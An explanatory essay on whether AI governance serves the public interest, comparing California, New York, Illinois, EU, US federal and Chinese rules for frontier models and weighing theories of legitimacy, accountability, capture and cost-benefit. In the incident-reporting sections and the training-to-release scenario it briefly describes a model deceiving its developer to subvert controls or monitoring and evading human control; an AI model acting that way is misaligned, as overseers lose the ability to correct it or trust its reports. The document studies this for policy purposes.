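# Does AI governance serve the public interest?

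## The institutions that govern advanced AI

AI governance consists of the laws, public agencies, company rules, courts and agreements that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Observers disagree about whether it serves the public interest, meaning the good of society as a whole. Some think the present arrangements work adequately and are improving, while others think they favour the industry, are too weak to deal with the dangers, or hold back a useful technology.

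The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and as of December 2026 no single authority governs them. The companies write their own rules for testing. US federal agencies examine models whose developers agree to it. California and the European Union impose legal duties, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027.

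### Companies and their boards

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and for responding when they become dangerous. Typically the company names a capability that worries it, such as expert help in making a biological weapon, decides what test result would count as dangerous, and lists the safeguards it will add once a model reaches that level. Companies started doing this without any legal duty. In May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of signatories at 20. The nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compares share four elements: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks.

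A company's executives and, above them, its board of directors decide whether to release a model. The board's authority comes from ordinary company law, to which AI-specific law adds a little. California, for instance, requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for safety concerns and pass staff reports from it to officers and directors every quarter. Boards also have a role under the Accord, the voluntary agreement on AI controls and audits that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

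### The US federal government

No US federal statute sets safety duties specifically for developers of frontier models. Congress was considering one, the FRONTIER Act, when the law firm Crowell & Moring published *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* in October 2026.

The main federal instrument is the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). It followed Anthropic's restricted release in April of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored some form of government review of models before release, then settled on a voluntary one.

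Under the order, agencies first build a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government up to 30 days of early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use the model first. Accounts differ on when the 30 days occur. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, places them before release to the trusted partners, while the Washington Examiner, in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), places them before the broader release. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the scheme, and it states that the section does not authorize compulsory licensing or pre-approval.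 It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Those prosecutions rely on existing criminal statutes.

Federal officials have binding powers over AI, but those powers come from laws on other subjects. On 12 June the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. An executive order of December 2025 also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

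### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. State lawmakers say the three states together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The three laws share most of their definitions. A *frontier model* is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Outsiders have to estimate training compute, so the number of models covered is uncertain. CSIS cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch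 AI that three models were above the threshold and around fifteen were within a factor of ten below it.

The legislators were concerned with *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

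SB 53 makes the companies' earlier voluntary practice a legal duty. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must publish any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. At or before each release, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

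Developers must also report *critical safety incidents*, which are defined more narrowly than the name suggests. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control over a model, counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

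Only California's Attorney General can sue over breaches of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025, penalty section). Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report certain concerns to the authorities, and may sue if the company retaliates. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

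The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows this approach with a few changes. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's owners and contact people. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because nobody examines the model. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and may write further rules on reporting and publication. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The final text has no whistleblower section.

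The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting 1 January 2028, to check their compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on measures such as on-site review and limits on note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first audit mandate of its kind in the country.

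All three states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. The public instead gets a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Act applies to every provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

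The European rules have two tiers. Providers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The stricter tier starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, can also place a smaller model in this tier. Providers in the stricter tier must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against attackers, and report serious incidents. The European definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one and includes violations of fundamental rights, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

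The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Companies that sign the Code commit to reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They also agree to outside evaluation of their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can find no suitable evaluator. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance some other way.

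These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU has postponed parts of the Act on high-risk uses of AI, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

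| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, heavier tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers above 10^25 operations, or by designation |
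| What they publish | Safety framework; report at each release | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| What they send to the authorities | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Same, plus disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus redacted audit report | Technical documentation on request; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
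| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; Financial Services office for disclosure statements | Attorney General; emergency-management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

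New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 for each day that a developer lacks a valid disclosure statement.

### China

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Providers are responsible for what their systems produce, and must not let them produce content that the state prohibits, such as calls to subvert state power. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the regulator. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.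 Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content.

### Testing institutes, courts and international bodies

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. The United States has CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models and setting standards, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. By mid-2026, CAISSI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Both institutes need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model, whereas the EU's AI Office can order an evaluation of a model on the European market.

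Older general laws apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. According to Crowell & Moring, those now investigating alleged harms from AI include private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors. Plaintiffs have also filed antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of coordinating to slow the pace of development. The state AI laws still allow all of these actions because they add to companies' other legal duties, although the New York and Illinois acts expressly give private citizens no right to sue for violations of those acts. In January 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to open an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images from its chatbot Grok.

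International bodies have the least formal power. Governments have met at AI summits, first in Britain in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and India. The British summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of shared concern about risk, and the Seoul summit produced safety commitments from AI companies. Neither document is binding, and no international agency can inspect a frontier model or stop its release.

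### One model from training to release

Suppose a large American company starts training a model in December 2026 and plans to release it in March 2027. Training will use more than 10^26 operations. The company earns well over $500 million a year, has signed the EU's Code, and plans to sell the model in all three states and in Europe.

The company does not need anyone's permission to start. Because the model will pass the European threshold, Article 52 of the AI Act requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. California already requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, including any commitments about securing the unreleased weights. If the company develops or operates the model in New York or Illinois, it must have a disclosure statement on file in that state on 1 January.

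By February the model is good enough for the company's own engineers to use. The company's framework has to describe how it manages the risks of this internal use, and the company sends the state authorities summaries of any assessments, normally every quarter. At this stage the company does most of the testing itself, against thresholds it chose. It can invite CAISSI to test the model and offer the federal government up to 30 days of access under the June order, but it doesn't have to do either. Giving outsiders the model only for evaluation does not count as deployment under the state laws, so it does not require a transparency report. The company has also signed the Code, which commits it to an outside evaluation, with the exceptions described above.

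The company itself then decides whether to release the model. American law requires no approval and no waiting period. The company must publish a transparency report by the time of release, summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, but the three state laws set no result that would bar the model from sale. The company's own framework can bind it, however. If it promised not to release a model with certain abilities until certain safeguards were in place, and releases it without them, the Attorney General of California or New York can seek a penalty. Illinois's framework duty starts only in 2028. Europe does not require a licence either, but the company must have its documentation, copyright policy and training summary in place and meet the risk duties of the heavier tier. The AI Office can investigate, and Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission restrict a model or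 have it withdrawn from the market.

If something goes wrong after release, the company has to work out which definitions the event meets. An intrusion that cripples a hospital network but injures nobody could be a serious incident in Europe, which the company would have two days to report under the Code, but fall outside all four American categories. If the model had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. In either case, people harmed by the intrusion could sue under ordinary law. Illinois law would first require an outside audit of the company's safety practices in 2028.

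## What would count as serving the public interest

An American company can train and release a frontier model without anyone's permission. Whether that serves the public depends partly on facts, such as how dangerous the models are. It also depends on what "the public interest" means and what the present rules are compared with, and people can disagree about both even if they agree on all the facts.

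### Three accounts of the public interest

The simplest account equates the public interest with what people want. In a democracy this usually means what majorities choose repeatedly, since a single vote may reflect a passing mood. Another account equates it with what makes people better off, whether or not they asked for it. Economists who take this view add up the gains and losses to everyone a policy affects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe both measures without choosing between them. On a third account, a policy serves the public if it came out of a fair procedure, in which the people affected had a say and the decision-makers had to give reasons.

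All three have problems. What people want depends on what they know, and few voters can follow a technology that changes every month. The journalist Walter Lippmann tried to get round this by defining the public interest as what people would choose "if they saw clearly". But then somebody has to judge what people would choose, and that person's opinion replaces the voters'. *Realizing the public interest* quotes Lippmann's line with approval, but its writer was less sure how to define the term after thirty years of editing a journal called *The Public Interest*.

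Adding up gains and losses hides who loses. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) gives the example of opening Europe's state monopolies to competition, which may have helped consumers, more in telecommunications than on the railways, but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. A fair procedure can still produce a bad policy, and the result depends on who takes part. The planning theorist Paul Davidoff argued that there is no single public interest, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya*.

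The accounts can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose most voters want a six-month delay before any new frontier model goes on sale. An economist calculates that the delay would do more harm, through late medicines and lost output, than it would prevent in accidents. The legislature holds open hearings and settles on two months. Six months, no delay and two months would each serve the public interest on a different one of the three accounts, even if everyone involved accepted the economist's figures.

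### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the quality that gives people good reason to accept an authority's decisions. Scharpf explains that governments need it because people who accept an authority will follow a rule that goes against their interests, even when they could easily ignore it. So a rule needs more justification the more it burdens the people it binds. An order to withdraw a model that millions of people use at work would need far more justification than a rule about the format of a model's documentation.

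That justification can come from participation or from results. Scharpf calls the first *input legitimacy*, which a government has when it responds to what citizens say they want, mainly because they can vote it out. The second, *output legitimacy*, comes from solving common problems effectively. Input legitimacy favours elected politicians with clear responsibility, while output legitimacy may favour courts and expert agencies that are protected from temporary majorities. Output legitimacy also involves a trade-off, because every additional body that can block an abuse of power can also block a useful decision. An AI regulator that needed three other bodies to agree before it restricted a model would be harder for a company to manipulate but slower in an emergency. In Scharpf's view, strength in one kind of legitimacy can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

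Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds the quality of the process between public participation and policy results, which she calls *throughput legitimacy*. It covers whether officials work competently and openly, answer for what they do, and listen to a fair range of interests. In her account, good procedure does little to make up for a policy that fails or that nobody voted for, but corrupt or biased procedure discredits a policy however well it works and however many people took part. Evidence about who drafted an AI rule therefore matters even if the rule turns out to be good.

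Some writers, including Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, use "legitimacy" to mean what people believe about an authority. Abiri warns that the public could reject AI makers' right to set the rules even if their systems are safe and useful. He argues that this happened with social media, where the platforms made it far easier to speak and organise, but people still asked why a few firms should govern public speech. Meta responded with an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions. Abiri thinks such a board can justify how the company uses its power but can't explain why the company should have it. However, the public may trust a careless regulator or distrust a careful one, so surveys of trust can't settle whether an institution deserves it.

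### Accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, offers a test that is easier to apply. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. It has three conditions:

- The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it.
- The forum can question the actor and pass judgement.
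- The actor may face consequences.

The definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. Publishing information isn't enough, because people with authority might never examine it. Consulting the public before a decision isn't enough either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. But the consequences can be informal, and a different body can impose them. An ombudsman who can only expose bad conduct may still be effective if parliament then acts. Bovens requires only the possibility of consequences, so a regulator that has never fined anyone can still hold companies to account.

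A company that publishes a safety framework under no legal duty is therefore only transparent. California's SB 53 adds duties to inform the state, and penalties. It looks weakest on questioning, because a company might have to defend its judgement before an outside body only if the Attorney General took an interest. In Europe, all three conditions have existed on paper since August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The US Commerce Department's testing centre can learn a lot about a model and question its developer, but it can't penalise a company that ignores the findings.

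Gaikwad and colleagues ask what an affected person can do, rather than what authorities can do. Their four questions are who is affected, what harm anyone tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the result. They applied these to governments' own use of AI by reading 49 governance documents from 19 US states and interviewing nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina had rules in force that let officials see which AI systems its agencies ran. Its guidance also told agencies to notify people AI might affect, but said that this created no enforceable right. The researchers call this pattern *visibility-first governance*, and see a risk that inventories and published plans will win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision.

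The study does not directly cover frontier models, but the same gap exists there. Under the three state laws, officials receive a developer's incident reports, but a person harmed in the incident has no right to see them and must rely on older laws to sue.

### Capture

An institution can satisfy these tests on paper and still serve the companies it regulates. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that this is normal. He held that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. People now identify Stigler with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

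Stigler starts from the state's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products, and fix prices. Citizens can't vote separately on every freight rule or oil quota, so they elect representatives with wide discretion, and an industry with a lot at stake has good reason to try to influence them. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

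Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. He also expected them where rail journeys were long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. His third factor was the quality of the roads, which the general public had reason to protect. All three worked in the expected direction, and together they explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. This is decent evidence that industries influence rules but much weaker evidence that they control them, since road quality mattered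 as well. A retrospective in ProMarket likewise treats Stigler's most famous line as an overclaim.

Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists now diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. Any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. One case they discuss resembles some arguments about AI. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to cotton-dust rules once they had complied, and concluded that the firms valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules might have lasted because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public liked the rules.

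They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, a critic has to do three things:

1. Set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

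SB 53 turned the leading companies' existing practice into law. Under Stigler's theory this looks suspicious, because the established companies had already paid most of the cost of complying. By the stricter standard, it proves nothing until a critic describes the law that the public interest required, shows that the legislature moved away from it, and traces the move to the companies. Charges that AI companies steer policy through lobbying, campaign money or control of expertise need the same evidence.

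The standard may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss, who devised it, admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. Even their best candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, is open to doubt. They accept that they may miss some real capture because they think false claims of capture are currently much more common. The standard also depends on a view of the public interest, which people dispute. Elhauge, in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, argues that nobody can call an interest group's influence excessive without first deciding what the right outcome would have been. Someone who thinks AI needs strict licensing will therefore see industry influence in light rules, while someone who thinks AI needs no special rules will see it in rules that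 burden small competitors.

Capture is *strong* when the public would be better off if the state abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. It is *weak* when industry influence makes the regulation worse but the public still benefits from it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that most and perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that AI companies influenced a law is usually a reason to repair it rather than repeal it.

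### What to compare the rules with

The distinction between weak and strong capture uses no regulation as its benchmark. Other benchmarks are possible, and the choice can change the answer. In a 1969 passage quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), the economist Harold Demsetz warned against what he called the *nirvana approach*. Someone who takes this approach compares an existing institution with an ideal one and concludes from the gap that the existing one has failed. Demsetz wanted people to compare real, flawed institutions with each other. They could still use an ideal as a standard, provided they measured every available option against it.

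Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made three mistakes likely. People assume the alternative must be better because the present arrangement is bad, forget that a remedy has costs, and design institutions for people who behave better than real people do. Both sides of the AI debate can make these mistakes. A critic of voluntary testing may imagine a regulator with expert staff, no political pressure and instant access to every model. A critic of regulation may imagine a market in which companies bear the full cost of every accident. The warning is hard to follow. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, says Demsetz's own work on property rights, published two years before the warning, was a perfect example of the error.

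"Adequate" AI governance can mean at least three things. It can mean better than no rules, which is a low bar. Scharpf defends a similar standard for international agreements because no country gets exactly what it wants from a negotiation, so reasonable voters can ask only that the result be better than no agreement. "Adequate" can also mean at least as good as any alternative that governments could realistically adopt, which is Demsetz's comparison. Or it can mean good enough for the risk, whatever the alternatives. An engineer uses this last meaning when she refuses to open an unsafe bridge even though it is the best one the town could afford.

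Demsetz's warning doesn't rule out that last meaning. If no feasible set of rules would make a technology acceptably safe, not building it yet is also a real option, and people can compare its drawbacks with those of the other options.

### The cost-benefit test

People who judge rules by their results often use a cost-benefit test. For a rule meant to prevent a disaster, the simplest version is:

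**(p₀ − p₁) × L > C**

Here p₀ is the yearly probability of the disaster without the rule, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is what the rule costs each year. The rule is worthwhile if the fall in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost. C should include the cost of compliance and the value of any benefits the rule prevents or delays.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $20 billion a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion. To pay for itself, the rule must cut the yearly probability of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points ($20 billion divided by $10 trillion). If the probability starts at 1%, the rule has to remove a fifth of the risk. If it starts at 0.1%, the rule costs more than it saves even if it removes the risk completely.

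Now let the starting probability be 1% and compare that rule, Rule A, with a cheaper one.

| Invented figures | No rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | 0 | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly probability of disaster | 1% | 0.75% | 0.85% |
| Expected loss avoided per year | 0 | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Net gain per year | 0 | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance of disaster within 20 years | 18% | 14% | 16% |

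Rule A is adequate if it only has to be better than nothing. If the legislature could have passed Rule B, which gains twice as much, Rule A is inadequate by comparison. Someone who finds a one-in-seven chance of disaster over twenty years intolerable will call both rules inadequate, but may still prefer Rule A, despite its lower net gain, because it leaves less risk.

These people agree about every number in the table, but they can also disagree about what the numbers leave out. The $10 trillion might stand for a million deaths valued at $10 million each. A person who also counts the lives of future generations might put the loss at $100 trillion, and Rule A would then need to cut the yearly probability by only 0.02 percentage points. Somebody else might object that the burden of Rule A falls on patients waiting for new treatments, who never agreed to bear it for everyone's safety. Another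 might reject Rule B, whatever its benefits, because the companies wrote it.

The main views about AI governance differ in a similar way. People who think it works adequately tend to compare it with the absence of rules a few years ago. Those who think it is too weak usually look at the risk that remains, and those who think it restrains AI too much look at C. The charge that governance favours the industry is often about who made the decision, so a positive sum doesn't refute it.

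Nobody knows the probabilities. For most industrial accidents an insurer can estimate p₀ from past cases, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Governments therefore face what Gaikwad and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people unprotected. The formula is still useful because it shows what someone must believe to support a rule. Anyone who supports a $20 billion rule to guard against a $10 trillion loss must believe that it cuts the annual risk by at least 0.2 percentage points, and others can ask them to justify that belief.

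### Two attempts to score AI governance

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of adequate AI governance. Most indexes tally the laws a country has passed or the strategies it has published, which are easy to count but may change nothing. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements in which public records confirmed the implementation of fewer than 40%. A better measure would track whether companies behave differently, and the best would track whether the harm that a rule targets becomes rarer. Bank regulators have at least turned "banks should be safe" into capital ratios that an auditor can check. Nobody has an equivalent for frontier models, so existing scores rest on one person's judgement of documents and institutions.

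Tony Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, made the more careful attempt in April. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six arrangements on six requirements drawn mostly from political theory. Two of them are legitimacy and accountability, and the accountability rating uses Bovens's conditions. *Corrigibility* means that outsiders can correct or stop the AI system. *Non-domination* means that the people affected can effectively contest decisions. *Subsidiarity* means that authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well, and *resilience* means that the arrangement keeps working when one part of it breaks. Each rating is strong, adequate, strained or failing, based on written indicators for each level.

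| | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
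| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost included the nuclear inspections because people often propose them as a template for AI. He doubts that they transfer well, since inspectors can count centrifuges but a test can't prove that an AI model lacks an ability.

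Rost rates the AI Act adequate on three criteria and strained on three. It has the strongest democratic backing in his sample, yet he rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because private standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical specifications without a similar mandate. He rates accountability as strained because the Act relies on companies to assess their own high-risk systems, and because only three of 27 member states had named both of their required authorities by early 2025. Non-domination is strained because civil-society groups lack the data to audit systems themselves, and because critics say the drafting of the Code of Practice favoured industry. On Schmidt's account, that complaint would harm the Act's standing even if the Code worked well. Corrigibility is adequate because authorities can withdraw products that break the rules. Subsidiarity and resilience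 are adequate because many national and European bodies share the work, although most were not yet running.

The companies' voluntary commitments do worst. They fail on legitimacy because the companies choose which risks to address, write the tests and interpret the results. They fail on accountability because no outside body can demand a justification. Rost's example is a 2025 revision of Anthropic's safety framework that outside observers thought weakened it. The commitments also fail on non-domination, because the people affected can't contest a release, and on resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's internal safety work breaks down. Corrigibility is only strained, because companies have delayed or restricted their own models. Subsidiarity is also strained, because each company applies its policy worldwide whatever local governments prefer.

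Rost designed this framework and did all the rating himself, and he says a second analyst could disagree. He marks the AI Act's ratings on subsidiarity and resilience as borderline. If both fell a level, the Act would be strained on five of the six requirements. He also accepts that a reviewer could mark the voluntary commitments as failing on corrigibility, or decide that subsidiarity doesn't apply to private companies.

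Other changes could raise the scores. Much of the evidence against the AI Act concerns high-risk products and national authorities, whereas the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models and gained its power to fine only after Rost wrote. Rost also treats SB 53 as a law about reporting, although it lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. A rater who counted that power could raise the companies' frameworks from "failing" to "strained" on accountability. Rost rates an arrangement "adequate" if it substantially meets a requirement, which doesn't establish whether the AI Act is better than no Act or than another law the legislature could have passed.

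The other attempt is a matrix by a single analyst, posted on an online forum in 2026, shortly before Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. It scores 21 laws, company policies and international declarations against 29 kinds of risk. Each document gets 0 if it doesn't mention a risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it contains some measures against it, and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The average score across all 609 combinations is 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight areas, only 2% of the combinations scored 3, nearly all of them in the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms. Even the best-covered area, the alignment and control of AI systems, averaged 1.04.

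The average is easy to misread because it goes down whenever an instrument ignores a risk, even one unrelated to the instrument's purpose. If three of the 21 instruments covered every risk with full enforcement and the other 18 covered none, the average would be 0.43, lower than the real one, even though enforceable laws would cover every risk. A different rater could use the best score that each risk receives from any instrument, or give binding laws more weight than declarations, and get a very different number. The scores also measure only what a text contains, and the analyst warns that a 3 doesn't mean a policy is any good. The detailed pattern is more useful than the average because it shows that eleven kinds of risk, including coordination in a crisis and the monitoring of models for deception, had almost no coverage anywhere.

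The two attempts give the companies' own frameworks nearly opposite rankings. In the matrix, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each score 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the AI Act. Detailed measures against a danger raise a score in the matrix, and the companies have written more of those than any legislature has. Rost, who asks whether anyone outside a company can make it follow its own measures, puts such frameworks at the bottom.

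## The case that AI governance is working adequately

Scores like these mostly rate individual instruments written for AI. People who think AI governance is working adequately look at a wider set of institutions, and they make three independent claims. The first is that laws that never mention AI already cover most of the harm it can do. The second is that companies have their own reasons to prevent harm, because they lose customers, staff and investors when their models cause it. The third is that governments do best to add rules in small steps, as evidence arrives and jurisdictions try different approaches.

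President Trump takes the most relaxed position. After he and company leaders signed the Accord in September 2026, he praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already amounted to regulation, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Policy analysts tend to defend one part of the view. CSIS treats the differing state laws as useful experiments, while Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than people suppose. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument, though they are far less satisfied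 with present institutions than Trump is.

### Existing law

A bank that rejects a loan applicant because of her race breaks American law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most high-risk sectors are already heavily regulated in ways that apply with or without AI, and that people who call AI a "wild west" are thinking only of rules about models. Aviation regulators, for instance, held AI to existing safety standards and could penalise companies that fell short.

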